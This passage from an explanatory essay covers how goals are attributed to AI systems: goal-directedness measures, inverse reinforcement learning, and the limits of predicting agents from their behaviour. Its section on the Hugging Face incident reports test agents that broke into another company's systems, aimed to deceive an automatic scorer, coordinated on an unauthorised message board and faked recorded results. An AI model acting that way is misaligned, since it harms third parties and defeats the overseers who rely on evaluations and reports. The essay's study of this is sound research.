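If the observer doesn't know what goal a system might have, she can compute the score for many utility functions and keep the highest. For the mouse, she needs to consider only a preference for the cheese, a preference against it and indifference. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the prediction. This search can miss the best function, so it gives a lower bound on the highest score. She can't do any of this with recordings alone, because she has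 to know how other policies would have fared in the same environment.

They also prove that if a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's outcome as towards next week's. This lets someone look for signs of the longer-term goal without waiting a week, but a high score for tomorrow's outcome doesn't show whether that outcome is what the system cares about.

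### Tests in a small world with a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. The agent gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than its chosen move would.

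The first experiment tested policies that take the best action except for some fraction of random errors. With 10% errors, the score for the true reward was 2.4. It fell to 0.20 with 50% errors and to nearly 0 with 70%. For the best-fitting utility function found using the network, the scores at the same error rates were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10.

In the other experiment, they computed optimal policies for goal regions of different sizes:

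| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Best score found by the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The network's scores stay high because the optimal policy goes to the nearest goal squares, so it looks like the policy of an agent that cares only about those squares. The best-fitting goal was therefore narrower than the one the policy was computed to achieve.

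Across the two experiments, an optimal policy for a single goal square scores 37.8, yet a policy that errs only 10% of the time scores 2.4. This is probably because MEG's candidate policies rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while the tested policies erred as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system that has a definite goal but pursues it clumsily could therefore get a low score.

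### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with chance, which is often a weak baseline. A thermostat that turns the heating on whenever a room is too cold gets the maximum score for keeping the room warm, but many people would hesitate to say that it wants anything. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare goals with a stronger alternative. They ask whether an observer should describe a system as an agent, by stating what it tries to achieve, or as a device, by stating how it responds to its inputs.

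Their method starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ]

The agent hypothesis is a mixture over possible goals and error rates, and the device hypothesis is a mixture over possible rules. In the idealised version, a description of *ℓ* bits has a prior weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, so each additional bit halves the weight.

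The thermostat is a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. A falling stone is a device, since an observer who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. Orseau and colleagues count the policy network of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as a strong candidate for agency even when it plays without any search. The network only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

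A simplified version of the method compares two explanations for how a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, it heads for a balloon by the shortest path, with some errors. If it is a device, it follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, and there are about 10<sup>14</sup> such tables. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the results favoured a device by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. They favoured an agent even more strongly, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. An error-prone attempt to reach the balloon explained that route much better than a table of reactions did.

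In another run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. This path favours a device by about a trillion to one if the observer assumes that an agent keeps one goal throughout, but it favours an agent by about 700 trillion to one if she allows for agents that occasionally change goals. A confident verdict can therefore depend almost entirely on which kinds of agent the observer includes. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

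### Willingness and ability

A mouse with a bad sense of smell may want cheese badly and seldom find it. Low scores on any measure that relies on success could therefore reflect a lack of ability, a problem that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also raises. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

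GD = (actual − random) / (capable − random)

"Actual" is the model's average result on a task, "random" is the average result of acting at random, and "capable" is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model is capable of 17 cm, and it builds towers of 16 cm, so its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A less able model that was capable of only 16 cm and built towers of that height would score 1.

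The hard part is finding out what a model is capable of. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks they could split into parts and tested each part separately. In the tower task, the model could measure the blocks, which were 5 to 10 cm tall, as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its error. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding errors of that size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average height of the simulated towers as their estimate of what the model could do.

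A second task gave the model the blocks' heights and asked it to divide all the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and interrupted 20% of its updates with a passage from Wikipedia. A fourth combined all of this with the noisy measurements. The researchers ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task and part of a task, with three, four and five blocks.

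Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than other models when they also had to decide what to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened it.

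Long conversations might have degraded the models' performance, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, which suggests that length wasn't the main problem. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures something about the model and not only the task. All eight models are old by now, and their ranking matters less than the method.

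The method assumes that a model tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one. It also measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that measures each block once would get the same score whether it was only partly committed to building the tower or fully committed to brevity.

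### Whether any behaviour fits some goal

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can always define one that assigns 1 to the action the system takes in each situation and 0 to the others. The mouse that always goes left maximises a function that assigns 1 to going left. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, one of Everitt's co-authors, raised this objection in 2018. It could make every claim that a system has a goal uninformative.

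MacDermott and colleagues reply that the observer can restrict the utility function to outcomes, leaving out the system's own actions. Some behaviour then fits no goal well. For example, a robot might always walk clockwise around a room of four squares, two by two. From the top right, it can go to the top left or the bottom right, and it goes to the bottom right. From the bottom left, it has the same two options but goes to the top left. If utility depends only on which square the robot is in, whichever of those two squares is better should be better from both places, so no such utility function makes walking clockwise the uniquely best policy.

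This protection disappears if the observer includes the policy's own actions among the things its goal could be about. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal very little. The observer has to pick some effect of the text instead, such as whether a program runs or a user changes her mind, and may pick the wrong one.

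The other reply is to prefer simple goals. It relies on Dennett's test for a real pattern, which is whether some description is shorter than a full list of the data. A utility function that rewards exactly the actions a system takes is about as long as a list of those actions, so stating it as a goal saves nothing. "Win at chess" is far shorter than a list of a strong program's moves. Orseau and colleagues' prior builds in this preference, because a goal that has to list the system's behaviour starts with a tiny weight and never ends up with more weight than the equivalent device.

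The reply from simplicity has a technical weakness. If the observer considers every possible program and ignores how long each takes to run, the devices include a program that can itself work out what any agent would do. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, which blurs the distinction. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising computing time, but their framework doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so nearly everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of a goal twice, which looks like an ad hoc fix. Still, simplicity answers the objection that attributing a goal is uninformative, even if the boundary between agents and devices stays vague.

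### Cheese, stones and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples concern systems that can't affect whether their supposed goal is achieved. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every strategy does equally well, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese as well as possible. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

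MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this may deal with the stone, but say that whether it deals with the black hole depends on what "affecting" the utility means, since the mouse does choose its own path. The proof requires only that all policies have the same average utility. If they do, the only candidate policy in step 2 is the completely random one, which predicts no better than chance. The result therefore covers the black hole as well as the stone, provided that the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole.

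Another objection is that if every behaviour scores 0, then 0 is the maximum, and all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This is true but harmless, because a score of 0 means that a behaviour is not directed towards the cheese at all.

Their objection about granularity is much harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want the cheese now or only want to claim it for later. An observer also has to distinguish a goal from one that adds a further condition, such as a tennis player's desire to win from a desire to win by a margin. MEG gives two such goals the same score if they rank the outcomes in the test in the same way. The problem arose in practice in CliffWorld, where the network found a narrower goal that fitted better than the true one.

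Replacing the cheese with something yellow and inedible would help tell some of these goals apart. MEG alone would not distinguish them, because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations a system actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues admit that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different places.

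Rajcic and Søgaard also object that goal-directedness is hard to measure when several agents interact. If two mice are after the same cheese, what one should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become intractable. An observer could treat one mouse's habits as part of the other's environment, but this fails if each adapts to the other. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness measures the fit between a system and a modelling framework. This seems right, but "in the eye of the beholder" is too strong, because once an observer has chosen the utility functions and the situations, the system's behaviour determines how well those functions predict it.

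### Preferences that no reward can express

So far, a goal has been a utility function, usually one that adds up rewards for being in particular states or taking particular actions in them. Some preferences don't have this form. For example, suppose a system will pass through two states whatever it does, and can go left or right in each. Suppose also that the only acceptable policies are "left in both" and "right in both".

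Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for going left in the first and second states, and *c* and *d* the rewards for going right. The values of the four policies are:

- left in both: *a* + *b*
- right in both: *c* + *d*
- left, then right: *a* + *d*
- right, then left: *c* + *b*

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the values of the two mixed ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies worth more than both mixed ones, because their total would have to be larger. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, since the discount applies equally to all four policies. Rewards can make either acceptable policy the best by itself, but they can't favour consistency in general.

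Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the mirror image of this example, in which the system must act differently in the two states. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on the earlier history. They prove that no Markov reward can capture certain tasks, whether a task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of possible histories. On a grid, "always move in the same direction" is such a task. To show that these tasks are not rare, they sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. They could express a smaller proportion of the sets when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

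Rewards based on history solve the two-state problem, because the reward for the second move can depend on whether it matches the first. They don't solve every problem of this kind. Suppose a bank's program must give the same answer to two applicants who differ only in name, but each run deals with only one of them. The record of a single run can't show a violation, so by the same arithmetic as before, no reward for a run can rank both fair policies above both unfair ones, however much history it takes into account. Fairness here is a property of the whole policy, including the answer the program would have given the other applicant.

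*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a later result by Bowling and colleagues that Markov rewards can represent preferences over policies exactly when those preferences satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice and a fifth about timing. The bank's rule breaks the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers each fair policy to each unfair one should also prefer a coin toss between the fair policies to a coin toss between the unfair ones. But both coin tosses give each applicant a 50% chance of approval, so their results are identical.

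An observer could easily miss a preference for consistency. If she sees a system go left in both states, "it wants to go left" predicts every move, so she has no reason to consider that it might want to make the same move both times. If the system remembers its first move, she could force it to go right in the first state and see whether it goes right in the second. If it has no memory, its behaviour can't show which of the two goals it has.

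Abel and Ho treat rewards as the syntax of a goal and preferences over policies as its meaning. Two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way, just as an active sentence and its passive version describe the same event. Yet they regard goals as representations that control behaviour, so on their view a goal can be an internal state even though its content is a ranking of whole policies. They also list formats that can express more than Markov rewards, including temporal logic and small programs that compute rewards. Failing to find a number attached to each state inside a system would therefore rule out only one way of representing a goal.

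## What observed behaviour leaves undecided

Maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how well a candidate goal predicts a system's behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each state a value, and the system learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer who knows the policy and how the environment responds to each action tries to infer the reward function. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this problem in 2000 and pointed out that it has no unique solution.

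Ng and Russell proved that a reward function fits an optimal policy exactly when the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. Each such comparison can exclude some reward functions, but infinitely many may remain. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to three causes. First, a reward that is the same everywhere gives the agent no reason to prefer any policy, so it fits any behaviour. Second, rewards have no natural unit or zero point, so values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Third, the observer may not have seen the agent in enough environments.

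Amin and Singh illustrate the last cause with an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, is mildly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen its path. Both explanations predict the same moves from every square of this maze. In a maze with different walls, the agent's route shows that it does value *y*. In a third maze, it goes to *y* instead of *x* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth, then 0.8<sup>4</sup>*y* must be greater than 0.8<sup>11</sup>*x*, so *y* is worth more than about a fifth of *x*.

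### Choosing the environments

If the observer can decide where every action leads, she can measure the rewards almost exactly. Amin and Singh's method begins by letting the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another, and its choice shows which state it prefers. A single environment can contain many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The observer finds the worst state in the same way.

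She then offers the agent a gamble from each remaining state *s*. It can stay in *s*, or it can take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. By varying α, she finds the point at which the agent is indifferent, where

*R*(*s*) = α × *R*<sub>min</sub> + (1 − α) × *R*<sub>max</sub>

With 1,000 states, it takes about ten experiments to find the best state, another ten to find the worst, and ten more to determine all the other values to within a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst. By comparison, Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid whose best square was worth 10, and with the best method that used a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

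The method requires the agent to behave optimally in every environment and to value the same things in all of them. An agent that behaved differently because it recognised a test would break the second condition. Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that an experimenter could rearrange an agent's world at will, and they offer a slower method for experimenters who can make only limited changes, such as moving the walls of a maze.

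### When nobody can run the test

An observer often needs to predict a system in a situation that she can't create beforehand. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what she can still conclude. Their assumptions are generous to her. She knows what the system is trying to maximise, and she has seen the results of every decision open to it in one environment. The system is also "grounded", meaning that its model of the world correctly predicts the effects of each decision in that environment, and it always chooses the decision that its model rates highest. (The model is a mathematical summary of how the system behaves. In the spirit of Dennett, Bellot and colleagues make no claim about what goes on inside.)

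The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart, and their blood pressure is at level 0 or 1. The doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at level 1. The table gives the outcome of each treatment, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, and shows two models that the AI might have of the drug's effects.

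| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcome (A, B) | With the drug, first model (A, B) | With the drug, second model (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen. They give the same results for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was at level 1 anyway, but differ on the other three types because no one has seen those patients at level 1. On the first model, A helps 20% of patients taking the drug and B helps 80%, so the AI would choose B. On the second, A helps 80% and B helps 40%, so it would choose A.

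Bellot and colleagues say that a system is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every model that fits the data rates some alternative higher. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out every decision except one. Their first theorem covers changes that fix some variable *Z* at a value *z*, like the drug. If *Y* is the utility, between 0 and 1, and *c* is what the system knows about the case, the observer can rule out a decision *d*\* if and only if there is another decision *d* for which

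E<sub>*d*</sub>[*Y* | *c*, *z*] P<sub>*d*</sub>(*c*, *z*) / [P<sub>*d*</sub>(*c*, *z*) + 1 − P<sub>*d*</sub>(*z*)] − {E<sub>*d*\*</sub>[*Y* | *c*, *z*] P<sub>*d*\*</sub>(*c*, *z*) + 1 − P<sub>*d*\*</sub>(*z*)} / [P<sub>*d*\*</sub>(*c*, *z*) + 1 − P<sub>*d*\*</sub>(*z*)] > 0

The first fraction is the worst result that *d* could have in the new situation, given the data, and the second is the best result that *d*\* could have. The observer can therefore rule out *d*\* only if the worst case for *d* is better than the best case for *d*\*.

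The medical AI has no information about individual patients, so both denominators equal 1. B certainly helps types 1 and 4, so its success rate with the drug is between 0.4 and 1. A certainly helps type 4 and fails type 1, so its rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. In the worst case for each, B's advantage over A is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's advantage over B is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. She has still learned something, because without any data both numbers would have been −1.

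No result for these two treatments could have let the observer rule out A, because only 40% of patients were at level 1. She can rule out A only if the share of all patients who are at level 1 and do well on B, plus the share who are at level 1 and do badly on A, is more than 1. Neither share can exceed 0.4, so the sum can't exceed 0.8. If 90% of patients had been at level 1, with B helping 80% of them and A helping 20%, the sum would have been 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44, and she could have predicted that the AI would choose B.

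Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. If the AI's model may be wrong by up to 0.1 (in a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions), the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI has learned to pursue its own measure of health, which agrees with the intended one at least 90% of the time when a patient is well by the intended measure, the bounds are instead −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to −1. The observer also learns nothing if she knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how. Data from further environments can narrow the bounds.

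In the main version of the example, the observer knows the AI's goal from the start but can't predict its choice because she doesn't know what it believes about the drug. Knowing a system's goal is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

### Recovering a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an observer can recover a model of the environment from a system's policy if the system can pursue a wide enough range of goals. They consider systems that receive a goal along with their observations, much as a language model receives an instruction. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the system's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy.

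The method offers the system choices between goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose a robot works next to a sticky door. An observer could tell it either to press a left-hand button and then have the door open at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or to press a right-hand button and then have it open more than 30 times. A competent robot presses the button for whichever result is more likely. By changing the number 30 until the robot's choice flips, the observer learns roughly how often the door opens. If an action has probability *P* of producing a given result, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

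√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / [(*n* − 1)(1 − δ)] )

For a door that opens half the time and a robot that performs perfectly, the error bound is 0.1 at 51 steps (*n* = 51) and 0.01 at 5,001. A robot that achieves half the best possible success rate needs about twice as many steps for the same accuracy.

The environment must be finite, fully visible to the system and governed by fixed probabilities, with every state reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less restrictive settings. But Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy need not reveal any of the probabilities if the system optimises only for the immediate result of its next action. A system can also satisfy their conditions with very little information about rare events.

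When Richens and colleagues say that general agents contain world models, they mean that the agent's policy encodes all the information in such a model. Their proof holds for any architecture, so it doesn't show that any part of the system represents that information. A dispositionalist can accept the theorem as it stands, while a representationalist will want to know how the system uses the information.

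Richens and colleagues also compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning works out a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method works out a world model from a policy and the goals the system is pursuing. Each method needs two of the three to find the third. This is awkward for someone who suspects that a system has a hidden goal, because she can't assume that it is pursuing the goals in its instructions.

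### A chess player who wants to lose

These methods also assume that the system is good at getting what it wants. People often aren't, and their mistakes are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who has to infer an agent's competence as well as its goal. They treat an agent as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a "planner", meaning anything that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

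Suppose a chess player wins nearly every game. There are at least three explanations:

- It wants to win, and it chooses good moves for winning. This is the pair (*p*, *R*).
- It wants to lose, and it always chooses the moves that are worst for that purpose. This is the pair (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* is the planner that does with any reward what *p* would do with its opposite. The two minus signs cancel, so the policy is the same.
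- It wants nothing, and it follows a fixed rule that gives a move for every position. This is the pair (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0), where *p*<sub>π</sub> produces the policy π whatever the reward is.

Watching more games won't help, because all three explanations fit even when the observer knows the whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Any reward function fits any policy if it is paired with the right planner. Armstrong and Mindermann were worried about AI systems that infer what people want and then act on it. Whatever policy such a system follows, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst mistake the system could make.

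Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a planner to its reward takes only a short instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. The fixed rule is that policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation that the player wants to lose is only two minus signs longer than the explanation that the player wants to win.

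For human beings, simplicity may even favour the wrong answer. A sensible account of a person has to identify her mistakes and their size. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is a million bits long, turning it into a fixed rule takes 100 more bits, and a sensible account of her mistakes takes 10,000 more. A prior that halves an explanation's weight for every additional bit then favours the fixed rule by a factor of 2<sup>9,900</sup>.

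These numbers are invented, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts are longer. They point out that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that people change their minds about their own. An account that separates someone's aims from her mistakes therefore seems to contain information that isn't in her behaviour. The shortest program for a person's policy might itself work by combining her aims with her biases, which would make the sensible account only slightly longer than that program, but the other explanations would still be about as short.

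This is consistent with the earlier point that "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of a strong chess program than a list of its moves, because a fixed rule needn't be a list. "Play whatever a player who wanted to win would play" is also a fixed rule, and it is hardly longer than the goal. Simplicity can show that a policy is organised around winning, but not whether to call winning the goal.

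Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely, and can't get these from behaviour alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody wants. The assumptions can also be wrong, and Skalse and Abate study this problem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

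### Whether there is a fact left to find

The medical AI and the chess player illustrate two kinds of underdetermination. With the medical AI, the observer doesn't know part of the policy. The AI would choose a particular treatment for patients on the second drug, and she could learn which by watching it treat some of them. With the chess player, she knows the complete policy, but incompatible goals still fit it.

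A dispositionalist can deny that anything is missing in the second case, because on that view there is no disagreement between two attributions that imply the same actions in every possible situation. Amin and Singh say this of reward functions that lead to the same choices in every environment, which they call "not really 'different'". Stalnaker's definition goes further and picks out one goal for the chess player, which wants to win because its moves tend to bring about wins.

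The definition can do this because it assumes that actions serve desires, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This assumption works well for a chess player but less well for someone who regularly acts against her own interests without false beliefs. According to the definition, she wants whatever her actions tend to achieve. An interpretationist can say that she is sometimes irrational, if that is part of the best overall interpretation of her behaviour. But two interpretations may be equally good, like Jones's and Brown's readings of Ella, and then the question of what she wants has no answer.

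A representationalist thinks that there can be a further fact and that it lies inside the system. This helps with the fixed rule. If the player is a huge table of positions and moves, nothing in it represents winning, but if it searches ahead for checkmate, something does. It helps much less with the player who wants to lose. Suppose one programmer records a win as +1 and has her program pick the move with the highest score, while another records a win as −1 and has his program pick the lowest. The numbers inside the two programs are opposite, but in both the representation of a win leads the program to play for a win. On Fodor's view, that role makes something a desire, so both programs want to win.

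The two programs share a policy but can behave differently once modified. If a developer reuses part of the second program and replaces "pick the lowest" with "pick the highest", the modified program will try to lose. Even a convinced dispositionalist therefore has a practical reason to look inside a system that somebody plans to modify. If nobody plans to modify it, the unobserved parts of its policy matter far more, because they include whatever the system will do next.

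### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, then investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

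The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that agents wrote down before acting. They had other AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined the attack at its busiest time for joining. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to a task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
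| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of the agents gave both reasons, so these counts don't separate the two main explanations. When the classifiers had to choose a primary motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that it didn't check the classifications in detail and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might look for records of other attempts to learn about the scorer.

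Better evidence comes from what the agents already had. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours, agents sharing an unauthorised message board had worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that was supposed to prove success. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them, while information about the scorer could have been very valuable.

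This argument depends on the agents' beliefs, and the crucial belief was false. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. An observer who assumed that the agents knew this would have concluded that they could already pass, looked for some other motive, and attributed the wrong goal to them.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which is hard to explain if each wanted only a passing score for itself. But several thought they had already lost their chance of passing. One reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero" and that a sacrifice was therefore rational. Helping the others is only weak evidence of altruism if an agent thinks it has nothing to lose.

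The agents' written reasoning is itself behaviour, and it might not reflect what caused their actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked some of the recorded results of their actions. It found little sign that they wanted to alter the record of their reasoning, and whenever they discussed tampering, they aimed to deceive the scorer rather than people.

An experimenter could separate the two main motives by changing the environment, as Amin and Singh recommend. She could give new agents either the scorer's code or the solutions, and see whether they still went looking for the other. METR couldn't do this with the model that mattered most, an internal OpenAI system that it had no way to run. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts its share of the activity at roughly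 5%. Even a clear result would not explain why the agents cared so much about passing, and the investigation did not cover how training had produced that behaviour.

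## Whether a goal spread across a network leaves anything to find inside

METR found it hard to tell whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted solutions or information about the scorer. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) contains an argument which implies that it might be impossible to settle this by finding both motives inside the model and seeing which one was active. Some neural networks mix together everything they have learned in the same weights, so no part of them can be the motive that caused an action while another motive stayed idle.

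The argument starts from common sense. Suppose Alice goes to her office because she wants to send some e-mail or to talk to her research assistant, who will be there. She has both desires, and either would have been enough, but common sense assumes there is a fact about whether she went because of the e-mail, the assistant or both. It also assumes that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that common sense treats beliefs and desires as separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. They call this "propositional modularity".

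### A network that stores sixteen facts

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge sentences about animals, to show what a mind without such states might look like. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights, plus five biases, which are numbers added to the totals that the hidden and output units receive. Each sentence was encoded as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the claim about it. For example, "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111.

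The training set contained ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two new sentences, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

No separate part of Network A stores "dogs have fur". Every answer draws on many of the 73 numbers, and each number contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether one stored fact, rather than another, played a causal role in a particular answer. They also trained a Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed throughout, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra fact, whereas a model that stores facts as separate items would simply have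 gained one item. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but they share no feature that can be described in terms of their weights and units.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs and desires do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. They took no position on whether human memory does work that way. Some critics doubt that we can learn much about minds from such a simple network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism (the study of cognition using neural networks) reports the objection that networks of this kind are too weak to explain even short-term memory.

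The argument is mainly a problem for representationalists who expect each belief or goal to have a separate state. It is less of a problem if beliefs and goals are dispositions, since Network A is disposed to answer that dogs have fur however it stores the information.

### Whether common sense cares about architecture

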